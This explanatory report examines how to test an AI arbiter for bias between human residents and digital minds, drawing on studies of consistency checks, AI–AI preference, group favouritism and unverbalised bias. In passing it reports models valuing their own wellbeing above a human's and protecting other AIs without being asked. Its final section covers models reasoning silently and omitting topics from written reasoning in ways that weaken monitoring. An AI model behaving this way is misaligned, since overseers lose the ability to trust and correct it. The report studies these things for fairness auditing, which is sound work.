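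Anthropic still uses the measure. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also covers political even-handedness. Anyone can download the prompts and the grader's instructions and repeat the test with black-box access.

The published score does not show how often the model favored each side, which is what matters most to a litigant. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader can choose "A is better", "B is better" or "similarly helpful", and the score counts only the last answer. A score of 95% on 1,350 pairs therefore leaves about 68 uneven pairs. The score would be the same whether these split 34 to 34, which suggests slight inconsistency, or 50 to 18, which shows a clear directional bias. Someone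 who reran the test could find the split by keeping the A and B counts.

The grader could also be biased. In the main results it was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. The two models differed on what counts as even-handed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A town might not accept an AI grader. It doesn't need any grader if each ruling names a winner or a number of megawatts, but it would need some kind of grader to check whether the arbiter's written explanations treat both sides with equal care.

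A party that reruns a test must also use the same *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic found that these instructions can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. A town that tested the arbiter without its courtroom instructions might be testing a model that behaves quite differently from the one in court.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each question written in several versions, from liberal-leaning through neutral to conservative-leaning. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models. The model stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. A paired-case test written in calm legal prose could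 miss this kind of bias, so some of the case files should include angry or desperate pleas like those real litigants make.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI also found political bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses. Most everyday questions give a model little opportunity to take sides, but an arbiter hears two sides in every case. A low rate of bias in ordinary use would therefore give the town and the digital minds very little evidence that an arbiter is impartial.

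### Consistency checks

Paired cases are one example of a consistency check. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for mistakes in answers that nobody could mark as right or wrong. They used rules of the form "if the inputs are related in this way, the correct answers must be related in that way". When a model's answers break such a rule, at least one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

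In one experiment on bail decisions, researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Few people would defend both decisions, even if they disagree about who should get bail.

Four similar rules could apply to an arbiter that allocates resources:

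1. *Paraphrasing a case changes nothing.* Two files that state the same agreed facts in different words should lead to the same ruling.
2. *Greater need never lowers a party's share.* If the town needs 22 megawatts instead of 20, and nothing else changes, it should not get less.
3. *Rankings are transitive.* If the arbiter puts a hospital ahead of a server hall, and the server hall ahead of a greenhouse, it should put the hospital ahead of the greenhouse. Otherwise, whoever schedules the hearings could choose the winner.
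4. *Splitting a case does not change the total.* If the digital minds file twelve claims for 100,000 minds each, instead of one claim for 1.2 million, they should get the same amount of power altogether.

The first rule follows from the definition of impartiality, because wording is not one of the agreed facts. The others depend on what the parties agreed. If they chose to maximize the months of life per megawatt, and each digital mind's need rose from 17 watts to 2,500, humans would now need less power to support, and the digital minds' share would correctly fall from 20 megawatts to 10. Under a rule of equal shares for every claimant, splitting one digital claim into twelve would entitle the digital minds to 12/13 of the power, or about 28 megawatts. The parties may not notice that they have agreed to this until a consistency check fails. Transitivity holds if the agreed rule gives each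 claim a single priority score, but it can fail if the rule compares claims on several criteria and favors the one that leads on most of them.

Existing models break rules of this kind fairly often. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had models compare pairs of answers to questions. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, about 15% of small groups of answers contained a contradiction, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Most of the contradictions involved ties. A method that used the judge's probabilities for each outcome, not just its verdicts, cut the rate to about 4%. A party with strict black-box access could not apply this fix itself, because it would not see those probabilities.

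More recent models are also unreliable on hard legal cases. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% with GPT-5.1, and 16% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on how much each model reasoned. With GPT-5-nano at minimal reasoning, it changed in 58%. Some of this was randomness, but for most of the models the winner changed more often than randomness could explain.

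White-box access, the ability to inspect a model's internals, makes inconsistencies easier to find. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts human rights violations from the facts of a case. Paraphrasing a random fact rarely changed its decision. They then looked inside the model to find the fact it weighted most heavily. Paraphrasing that fact reversed half of the decisions in which the model had found no violation. If the data centre's operator hosted the arbiter, the operator could search for wordings that help the digital minds, while the town would have to guess.

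Passing the checks is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model can improve on one rule while getting worse on another. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between its answers to a question and its negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between its answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

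Even a perfectly consistent arbiter can be biased. For example, an arbiter might count each megawatt of digital need as only 0.8 megawatts, then divide the power in proportion to need. The town and the data centre each need 20 megawatts, so the town would get 16.7 of the available 30 and the digital minds would get 13.3. This arbiter obeys all four rules: it ignores wording, gives more to a party whose need grows, ranks claims by a single number, and treats twelve small claims like one large one. A paired-case test would expose the bias, because the same claimant would get 16.7 megawatts as a human and 13.3 as a digital mind.

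### When one side argues better

Both copies of a paired case contain the same arguments. In a real hearing, each side writes its own, and the digital minds might write much better ones than the town does. An arbiter could therefore pass every paired-case test and still rule for the digital minds most of the time.

Suttle and Lillis measured how much this could matter. They chose 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. For each trial, Suttle and Lillis randomly drew a case and two opposing arguments written by different advocates. Because every advocate argued both sides equally often on average, its win rate reflected its skill rather than the strength of its cases.

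Advocacy affected all 20 AI judges. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 90% of the time. The large commercial models were generally harder to sway than the large open-weight ones.

Suttle and Lillis point out that a fair hearing requires a judge who can change their mind without simply following the more skilful lawyer. A low score on their measure of persuadability can be a sign of incompetence. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable judge when it heard both sides. But it often changed its ruling when the order of the arguments changed, and when it heard only the argument against its original view, it switched sides 82% of the time, so it probably could not tell which of two arguments was stronger.

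Whether an arbiter is partial when it favours the better-argued side depends on why the argument won. Suppose the parties have agreed that contracts matter, and the digital minds' advocate points out that the town's contract expired last year. An arbiter that takes this into account is doing its job, even if the town's advocate would have missed a similar point. If the advocate wins because of a more confident tone, the arbiter has relied on something neither side agreed was relevant. This need not be a bias towards digital minds as such, since a human with the same advocate would benefit too. But if digital minds usually have the better advocates, the effect on the town is much the same as if the arbiter had that bias.

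Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that content matters. They had some advocate models compete against copies of themselves, and gave only one side a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. It is therefore unclear how much of the stronger advocates' advantage came from style.

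The parties could reduce the problem by using the same advocate model for both sides, with the same limits on length and preparation time. They could also test for it by swapping the advocates while keeping the human and digital labels fixed. If the winner often changes, the town has a reason to demand equal representation or a different arbiter. Banning advocates would be worse for the town if the arbiter overlooked facts that an advocate would have raised.

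### Exchanging a human for a digital mind can change the case

The main objection to paired-case tests is that humans and digital minds are not interchangeable. If only the digital claimant could resume from a backup after a power cut, an arbiter that rules differently when the labels change might be responding to the backup rather than the label. Differences in copying ability, speed and energy needs raise the same problem.

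Hu and colleagues could handle the equivalent problem with occupation because Chinese law specifies when occupation matters. The town and the digital minds have no such law, so they have to rely on the list of relevant facts they agreed on beforehand. The test files should state each of those facts for both claimants. For example, a file might state that neither claimant has a backup or can be copied, that both live at the same speed, and that each needs 2,000 watts. If the parties have also agreed that what a mind is made of is irrelevant, changing the labels alters no relevant fact, so any consistent difference in the rulings is evidence of directional bias.

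Testers could also vary the relevant facts separately. For example, they could vary four yes-or-no facts: whether the claimant has a backup, whether anyone can copy it, whether it runs faster than a human, and whether it needs little power. Combined with the human or digital label, these give 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 versions of each dispute, which form 16 pairs that differ only in the label. Comparing versions that differ only in one fact shows how much weight the arbiter gives to that fact. Twenty-five disputes would produce 400 label pairs, but the analysis would have to account for the lack of independence between pairs from the same dispute.

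An arbiter that has read a great deal about software might assume that someone could restore the digital mind, even if the file says otherwise. Testers can check by asking it, in a separate conversation, what would happen to each claimant without power. If the answer mentions a backup that the file rules out, they should rewrite the file. Some versions will also look odd, such as one in which a human can be copied and needs 17 watts. This makes the test easier to recognise, and some models behave differently when they recognise one. The choice of disputes also matters, so neither side should write all of them.

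Agreeing on which facts are relevant does not settle how much each should count. Suppose the parties agree that backups matter, and the arbiter treats a three-month shutdown with a backup as almost no loss. Nearly all the claimants harmed by this will be digital, but swapping the labels "human" and "digital" in a test case will not change the ruling, because the arbiter would treat a human with a backup the same way. The digital minds could prove that the arbiter was wrong only if the agreement specified a weight, for example that three months of suspension counts as three months of lost life.

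Many digital minds also have no plausible human counterpart. Suppose one mind splits into a thousand copies for a week, and the copies then merge and share their memories. The parties might disagree about whether the claim belongs to one mind or a thousand, and no human version of the case file would be believable. Consistency checks could still show, for instance, that the arbiter counts the copies as a thousand minds when they ask for electricity and as one when they ask for votes. But an arbiter that always counted them as one mind would pass these checks, and the parties would still have to decide whether that was fair.

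## Experiments on whether models favour AIs or humans

Before commissioning hundreds of paired cases, the town and the digital minds might ask whether existing models tend to favour AIs or humans. In the closest experiments, models chose products, judged prose, placed bets and split points, but no model had to rule on what a human or a digital mind is entitled to. The experiments needed only black-box access, so either side could repeat them on a proposed arbiter.

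### Human prose against model prose

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (*AI–AI bias*, 2025) tested whether models favour things that a model has described. They collected 109 product listings, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries, all written by humans. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) then wrote their own versions. For each product, the models worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human listing.

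The same five models then saw two descriptions of the same item, one written by a human and one by a model, and chose which to recommend. They were not told who wrote either text. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order. Thirteen research assistants judged some of the same pairs, also without being told who wrote them. The table shows how often each group chose the model's text.

| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: humans | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: humans |
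|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products and small for films. The film comparison is also the weakest, because the models wrote the film summaries from only a title and a year, so the two versions could differ in content as well as style.

An arbiter that prefers AI-written text could favour the digital minds without knowing who the parties are, if the residents and the digital minds each wrote their own submissions. A paired-case test would miss this, just as it would miss a difference in advocates' skill. The town could pay for a model to write its submission. Laurito and colleagues call this kind of cost a "gate tax" and note that it falls on people who have done nothing to deserve it.

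### The dispute over the human comparison

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that models might be reacting to a familiar style, not to AI authorship itself. Yu added that some of the human texts might be worse, especially if amateurs wrote them, in which case part of the apparent bias is good judgment.

Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) responded in *Reply to Yu et al* that online sellers often hire professionals to write listings, and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. They had recruited human judges because model prose might really be clearer, and they count as bias only how much more models prefer it than humans do. They accept that style may explain the result, but argue that style is still a bad reason to think a product is better, and that the harm to humans is the same either way. Both sides want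 larger and more varied groups of human judges, since only six human assistants judged each type of text.

The digital minds might object to using humans as the standard, because any taste that the arbiter shares with digital minds but not with humans would then count as bias. If the parties agree that prose style is irrelevant, they can use a benchmark of 50% instead, since two texts with the same facts should win equally often. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 39 percentage points more often than this benchmark, and the research assistants chose them 14 points less often. The town could cite the first figure as evidence against an AI arbiter, and the digital minds could cite the second as evidence against a human one.

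### Whether models prefer their own text

A digital party built on the same model as the arbiter might have an extra advantage. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for one by reanalysing 21,828 choices from Laurito and colleagues' experiment. The same five models wrote the texts and chose between them, so the results for each type of item form a five-by-five grid, with a row for each writer and a column for each chooser. The own-model premium is the average result on the diagonal, where each model judges its own text, minus the average elsewhere. Each model appears on the diagonal once as writer and once as chooser, so a model whose texts every chooser tends to pick cannot create a premium by itself.

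For products, models chose the model-written text 78.8% of the time when they had written it themselves and 77.5% when another model had, a premium of 1.3 points. Across all three types of item, the premium was 1.9 points. To test whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen gave a premium at least as large, so *p* = 17/120 ≈ 0.14. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 3.

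By comparison, each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. A preference shared by all these models would therefore have been a bigger risk to the town than a model's preference for its own writing, and replacing one of them with a rival company's model would not have helped much.

The order of the texts affected the models' choices far more than who wrote them. In one set of runs, a model chose the first text 92% of the time, and in another, a model chose it 11% of the time. Leaving out the choices that order had decided changed results by up to 42 points. Llama, for instance, chose its own product descriptions about 20 points less often than other models', but order had decided 72% of its choices about its own descriptions, compared with 26% for the others. Without those choices, Llama favoured its own descriptions by 2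 points.

A habit like this can hide a bias completely. An arbiter that always ruled for the party described first would pass a paired-case test, because swapping the labels would never change which claimant won. Testers should therefore run each pair again with the parties in reverse order.

Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question matters to the company's business. Anyone can recompute the figures from the original public data.

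### What happens when a label names the writer

Laurito and colleagues hid the writers' identities, whereas in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) told participants who had written each passage, sometimes falsely. They took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one short anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose which version better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or Cockney slang. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

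| Labels on the passages | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Reversed | 64.1% | 61.5% |

The models chose GPT-4's text 34.3 percentage points more often when the labels were reversed than when they were correct, compared with 13.7 points for people. All 13 models favoured the text labelled as human. Queneau's fame does not explain this, because the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect. In a larger experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14 models, and the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

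The labels affected judgements even when the rule was clear. One style, the lipogram, here required avoiding the letter *e*. GPT-4's attempt contained nine *e*s, while the human version had none. Models still chose GPT-4's attempt 64% of the time when it was labelled as human-written, compared with 29% when it was labelled correctly. People chose it less often with the human label (18%) than with the correct one (39%). A town and a data centre that agreed on a precise rule would still need to check whether the arbiter applied it equally strictly to both.

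Haverals and Martin also compared 5,846 pairs of the models' explanations for their choices. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with reversed ones. When both explanations discussed whether a passage had followed a formal rule, they favoured different passages 30% of the time, compared with 9% when both discussed clarity. A losing party could therefore read a sensible explanation of a ruling and be unable to tell that the arbiter would have argued for the other side if the labels had been reversed.

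These experiments took place in the first half of 2025 and concern literary style, where people often care who the author is. A model might rate a sonnet lower because an AI wrote it and still treat an AI's claim to electricity fairly. But the results show that a model could be biased against AIs as well as towards them.

### Trusting an expert and betting on one

The outcome of the dam dispute might depend on a forecast. If a human engineer predicted rain in three weeks and the data centre's forecasting program predicted none for three months, an arbiter would have to decide which prediction to believe.

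Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested in two ways whether language models trust humans or algorithms more. In mid-2024, they asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. All eight rated the human higher on average, by margins ranging from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for Llama 3 70B.

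They then showed the same models the predictors' track records. For six tasks, such as diagnosing heart disease or predicting students' performance, a model saw ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. Since the human was the better predictor in half of the trials, an unbiased model would have bet on each equally often. Instead, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time for students' performance. Even for heart disease, where the preference was weakest, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%, and gave no clear preference in the rest.

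This often meant betting on the worse predictor. When the human was better, the smaller models still bet on the algorithm about two-thirds of the time. The larger models did this much less often, and GPT-4 Turbo usually picked the better predictor, whether human or algorithm. When Bo and colleagues presented both predictors as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference between them, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the difference.

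In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The results had changed in several ways:

- *Ratings.* The average gap in trust was close to zero. Only GPT-5 had a significant one, and it favoured the algorithm. Yet all six models gave the algorithm the higher rating more often than chance would explain.
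- *Bets.* The models were much better at finding the stronger predictor. They still seemed to do so more easily when it was the algorithm, but this difference was just short of significance (*p* = 0.06).
- *Ratings compared with bets.* The 2024 models mostly favoured humans when they gave ratings and algorithms when they bet. The newer models favoured algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets.

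A model can rate the algorithm higher than the human in most comparisons even if the average difference between their ratings is zero. For example, if it rates the algorithm 5 points higher on eight tasks and the human 20 points higher on two, the differences cancel out, but the algorithm wins 80% of the comparisons. Reporting only the average would make this model look neutral.

The 2024 models' ratings also depended on wording. They rated an "LLM agent" (an AI built on a language model) lower than an "algorithm", and an "expert algorithm" higher. None of these terms exactly describes a digital mind, so we can't infer from these results how the models would treat one.

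### Exchange rates between human and AI wellbeing

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closest to asking how much a model values each side. They estimated how many units of one good a model would give up for another, including the wellbeing of particular humans and AIs. The method works as follows:

1. Show the model two possible states of the world, such as different amounts of healthy life for different beings, and make it answer "A" or "B".
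2. Repeat this for many pairs, with the options in both orders.
3. Give each outcome a score, called a utility, that best explains the choices. The model treats each utility as a bell curve. If one outcome's average exceeds another's by as much as the combined spread of the two curves, the model should choose it about 84% of the time.
4. For each good *X*, fit a curve to the utilities of different amounts *N*: *U*<sub>*X*</sub>(*N*) = *a*<sub>*X*</sub> ln *N* + *b*<sub>*X*</sub>.
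5. Find the amounts of two goods that have equal utility. Their ratio is the exchange rate.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The choices also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some humans. The researchers note that a model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

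These results sound alarming for the town, but the exchange rates are sensitive to the fitted curves. Suppose a model chooses a year of healthy life for an AI over a year for a human in 76% of trials, which puts the AI's year 0.7 units higher if the combined spread is 1. Setting the utilities equal gives the number of human years worth one AI year:

*N* = exp(0.7 / *a*<sub>human</sub>).

The answer is about 2 years if the slope *a*<sub>human</sub> is 1 and about 10 if it is 0.3, even though the model's preference between one AI year and one human year is the same in both cases. With the smaller slope, the model's choices depend less on the number of human years, so it takes many more of them to make up the difference. A tenfold exchange rate is therefore weak evidence that an arbiter would give one side ten times as much power.

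Making the model choose causes another problem, because a model that considers two lives equally valuable can't answer "equal". If it breaks every tie in favour of the same life, its choices look like a strong preference. If it breaks ties by always answering "A", asking again with the options swapped cancels this out, and it correctly looks indifferent. But a model with a real preference and the same habit would look more indifferent than it is.

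Newer measurements also give reasons for caution. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) applies the method in five deployment contexts to 50 outcomes, including saving human lives, AIs gaining power, and the model's own preservation. It reports that context changes a model's preferences. Covering all 510 of the original outcomes in five contexts would have taken about 13 million questions per model, so a litigant with a small budget could test only some of them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) refits such utilities from thousands of choices per model and topic, and reports a gap between them and models' behaviour. If arbiters show the same gap, a model could rank AI wellbeing above human wellbeing on a questionnaire and still apply an agreed rule correctly.

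### Dilemmas that affect humans or AIs

A model's choices in more detailed stories can also reveal what it values. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has been faking its test results, but exposing it would halt promising trials for dying patients. Each possible action supports some of 16 values, such as truthfulness or care. The values gain or lose points depending on which action the model picks, as chess players do in a rating system.

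Chiu and colleagues ranked each value separately for cases where it concerned a human and cases where it concerned an AI. On average across ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when a human was affected, and privacy 5.9 places higher. Communication ranked 6.3 places higher when an AI was affected, and truthfulness 3.8 places higher. Digital minds might worry about the justice result, since an arbiter that gives less weight to justice for AIs could undervalue their claims.

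The comparison is much looser than a paired-case test because the situations could have differed in many other ways. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided whom each value concerned. Chiu and colleagues also suggest that the meaning of justice or privacy may be less clear when the affected party is an AI. More capable models ranked values more similarly for humans and AIs, with a correlation of 0.85 between capability and similarity.

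When asked directly which values mattered more, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th out of 16, but it came first in the ranking revealed by their choices in the dilemmas. Over all 16 values, the correlation between stated and revealed rankings was slightly negative for both models. A developer that published only its arbiter's stated values would tell the parties very little about how the arbiter would rule.

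### Judges that make the same mistakes as a party

Żatuchin found no sign that models favour their own prose, but models can still favour other models that give similar answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions were right. The researchers measured how similar two models were by how much more often the two gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones, than their accuracy would predict.

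All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similarity partly reflects accuracy, so some of this was deserved, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. In one example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

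This is consistent with the reanalysis of Laurito and colleagues' data. The texts in that data described the same item, so a judge had little to agree or disagree with. When a judge has to decide whether an answer is true, an answer containing a mistake the judge would also make will look correct to it. Żatuchin makes the same distinction about an older experiment, in which models favoured their own text by about 15 points. The models had written that text to answer a question, so it also contained claims they would already judge to be true.

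The danger is that the arbiter will misjudge disputed facts. Suppose the arbiter and the digital minds run on the same model, which overestimates how much cooling a data centre needs in hot weather. The arbiter would probably accept the digital minds' inflated figure, even if nobody told it who had submitted it. Measuring the data centre's power use would protect the town better than hiding the parties' names.

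### Splitting points between groups

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 AI agents into two groups. An agent chose one of 13 ways to split points between two others, where giving more to one meant giving less to the other. The agents favoured members of their own group when both groups were AIs, but when they learned that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared and they chose splits close to the middle.

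Wang and colleagues think the agents had a general habit of favouring their own group, and that a separate norm of treating humans well held it back. The favouritism could return when the agents doubted that the others were really human. An arbiter like this might treat the town's residents fairly and still be unreliable in a dispute with an uploaded human, whom it could class as human or as digital.

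Models differ widely in how much they favour their own group, and newer models do not always do so less. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, gave AI agents arbitrary group names, such as Blue and Gold, and had them split ten points between a member of each group. Most of the 18 models favoured their own group, and those that clearly did typically gave its member about 6 points more than the other group's, as in a split of 8 to 2. The gap was about 4 points for GPT-4o and 9 for the newer GPT-5.4. When agents could keep points for themselves, the typical gap shrank to about 2 points. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points about evenly in both versions.

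The version with larger biases is more relevant to an arbiter, which resembles the agents that could keep nothing because it gives away power it could never use. But small changes in wording affected that version's results. When Chen deleted a sentence reminding agents that they would receive nothing, the share of 10-to-0 splits fell from over half to a quarter.

The agents' favouritism also depended on how the groups had treated each other in the past. When Chen wrote a history in which the groups treated each other equally, favouritism fell to about zero in all 15 OpenAI models tested. When an agent's own group had favoured the other side, the agent favoured the other side too. Even GPT-6 Astra responded strongly to a history in which each group had favoured itself. A case file that described years of hostility between the town and the data centre might therefore trigger a bias that short,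 neutral test files would not.

These agents were all AIs, so the experiment did not compare humans with digital minds. Each agent also belonged to one of the two groups, whereas an arbiter is supposed to belong to neither. It is not yet known whether an AI arbiter would treat digital minds as its own group, but *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that leading models can act to protect another AI without being asked.

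### Why the results disagree

The experiments measured different things. Hiding who wrote a text shows which prose a model finds convincing, while adding a label shows how the model responds to being told that a human or an AI wrote it. A trust rating gives the model's general opinion, while a bet shows how it acts when it can see a track record. The AIs also played different roles, as writers, forecasters or members of a team. A model that distrusts AI poetry need not also distrust an AI's forecast, or think that an AI deserves less electricity.

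Two of these effects can hide each other in the same case. Suppose the agreed rule gives the digital minds 20 of the dam's 30 megawatts. An arbiter gives 2 extra megawatts to a side whose submission a model wrote, and takes 2 away from any party with the label "digital". Here is what the digital minds would get, depending on the format:

| Format | Digital minds' share |
|---|---|
| Residents and digital minds write their own submissions, with labels | 20 MW |
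| The same submissions without labels | 22 MW |
| Labels, but both submissions in the same style | 18 MW |

An auditor who hid the labels would conclude that the arbiter favours digital minds. One who used the same prose for both sides would conclude that it favours humans, and one who checked only the award in the ordinary hearing would find nothing wrong, because the two biases cancel out there. They would no longer cancel out if the town hired a model to write its submission. The digital minds would then lose their advantage in style but still be disadvantaged by the label, and their share would fall to 18 megawatts.

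To separate the effect of the prose from the effect of the label, the parties could test human and model prose under both human and digital labels, keeping the facts the same. They should also vary the wording of the questions. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) describes a study that did this, collecting 11,528 responses with several question templates and dividing the variation between its sources. If an arbiter's apparent bias changes direction when testers reword the question, neither side should rely on the result from a single wording.

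The format closest to the real hearing, with full submissions, the actual labels and a division of megawatts, deserves the most weight. Published results also go out of date. Most of the models in these experiments are now old, and in Bo and colleagues' trust ratings, the preference for human experts disappeared within about 18 months.

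## Audits of the model's reasoning and internal workings

Someone who checks only an arbiter's rulings can miss two biases that cancel out. To find out what produced a ruling, a party can read the reasoning the arbiter writes before it decides. A party with white-box access can also examine the activity inside the model.

### Factors that the reasoning leaves out

An *unverbalised bias* is a factor that changes a model's decisions but is not among the reasons it writes down. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 judged two loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions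 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, it cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses.

Suppose testers write 1,000 requests for emergency power, each in a human and a digital version. The arbiter grants only the digital version in 60 pairs and only the human version in 20. The approval rate is therefore 4 percentage points higher for digital claimants, a gap far larger than chance would explain. If the arbiter cites the claimant's identity in its reasoning in 8 of those 80 pairs, the bias counts as unverbalised, because the share is below the 30% limit set by Arcuschin and colleagues. If it cites identity in 40 of them, it is just as biased, but anyone who reads the reasoning can see the bias. Saying that identity is "not a factor" also counts as citing it, but repeating the case file does not.

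Their method looks for such biases automatically:

1. A program sorts the case files into 10 groups of similar ones and picks three from each.
2. A language model reads those 30 files, but not the tested model's answers, and proposes facts that might affect a decision.
3. It writes instructions for making two versions of any file, one that adds or stresses the fact and one that removes it. Another model rejects proposals whose versions would differ in other ways too. In the experiments, it rejected 42%.
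4. The program drops any fact that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.
5. The tested model decides both versions of about 200 files, then of more at each stage. The program drops facts that the model cites too often where its decision changed, as well as facts that look unlikely to reach significance.
6. The program reports the facts that still have a significant effect after a correction for the number of facts tested.

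Arcuschin and colleagues tried this on seven models in hiring, loan and university admissions tasks. All seven had biases that did not appear in their stated reasoning. In hiring, five favoured women and five favoured people with names that sound Black, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. The method also found effects that earlier researchers had not looked for. Two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones, without giving tone as a reason. If digital minds write more formally than the town's residents, an arbiter with this bias would favour the digital minds.

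To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain facts without saying so. The method detected 34 of the 40 biases and got the direction right each time.

Either party could run this test with black-box access if it can see the arbiter's reasoning. The method can only test facts that someone proposes, so each side should propose any it suspects of biasing the arbiter. It also leaves out biases that a model states openly, so the parties would still need ordinary paired-case tests. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalised biases in admissions because it discussed most demographic facts in its reasoning, sometimes as a point in the applicant's favour.

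### How much written reasoning reveals

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes a hiring experiment that found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signs of the candidate's race or gender changed. Its reasoning did not acknowledge either factor in any of these cases.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's written reasoning may be more informative when the model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps. A model that screens résumés, by contrast, can easily produce a respectable reason for a decision it would have made anyway. In the dam dispute, an arbiter might have to write out how many months of life each megawatt provides, but it could form a view of what a suspended mind loses without writing anything.

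Models now need to write out much less of their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported the institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

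Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests don't show how often models leave topics out without being told to. But whoever writes the arbiter's courtroom instructions could tell it never to mention which claimant is digital, so both parties should insist on reading those instructions.

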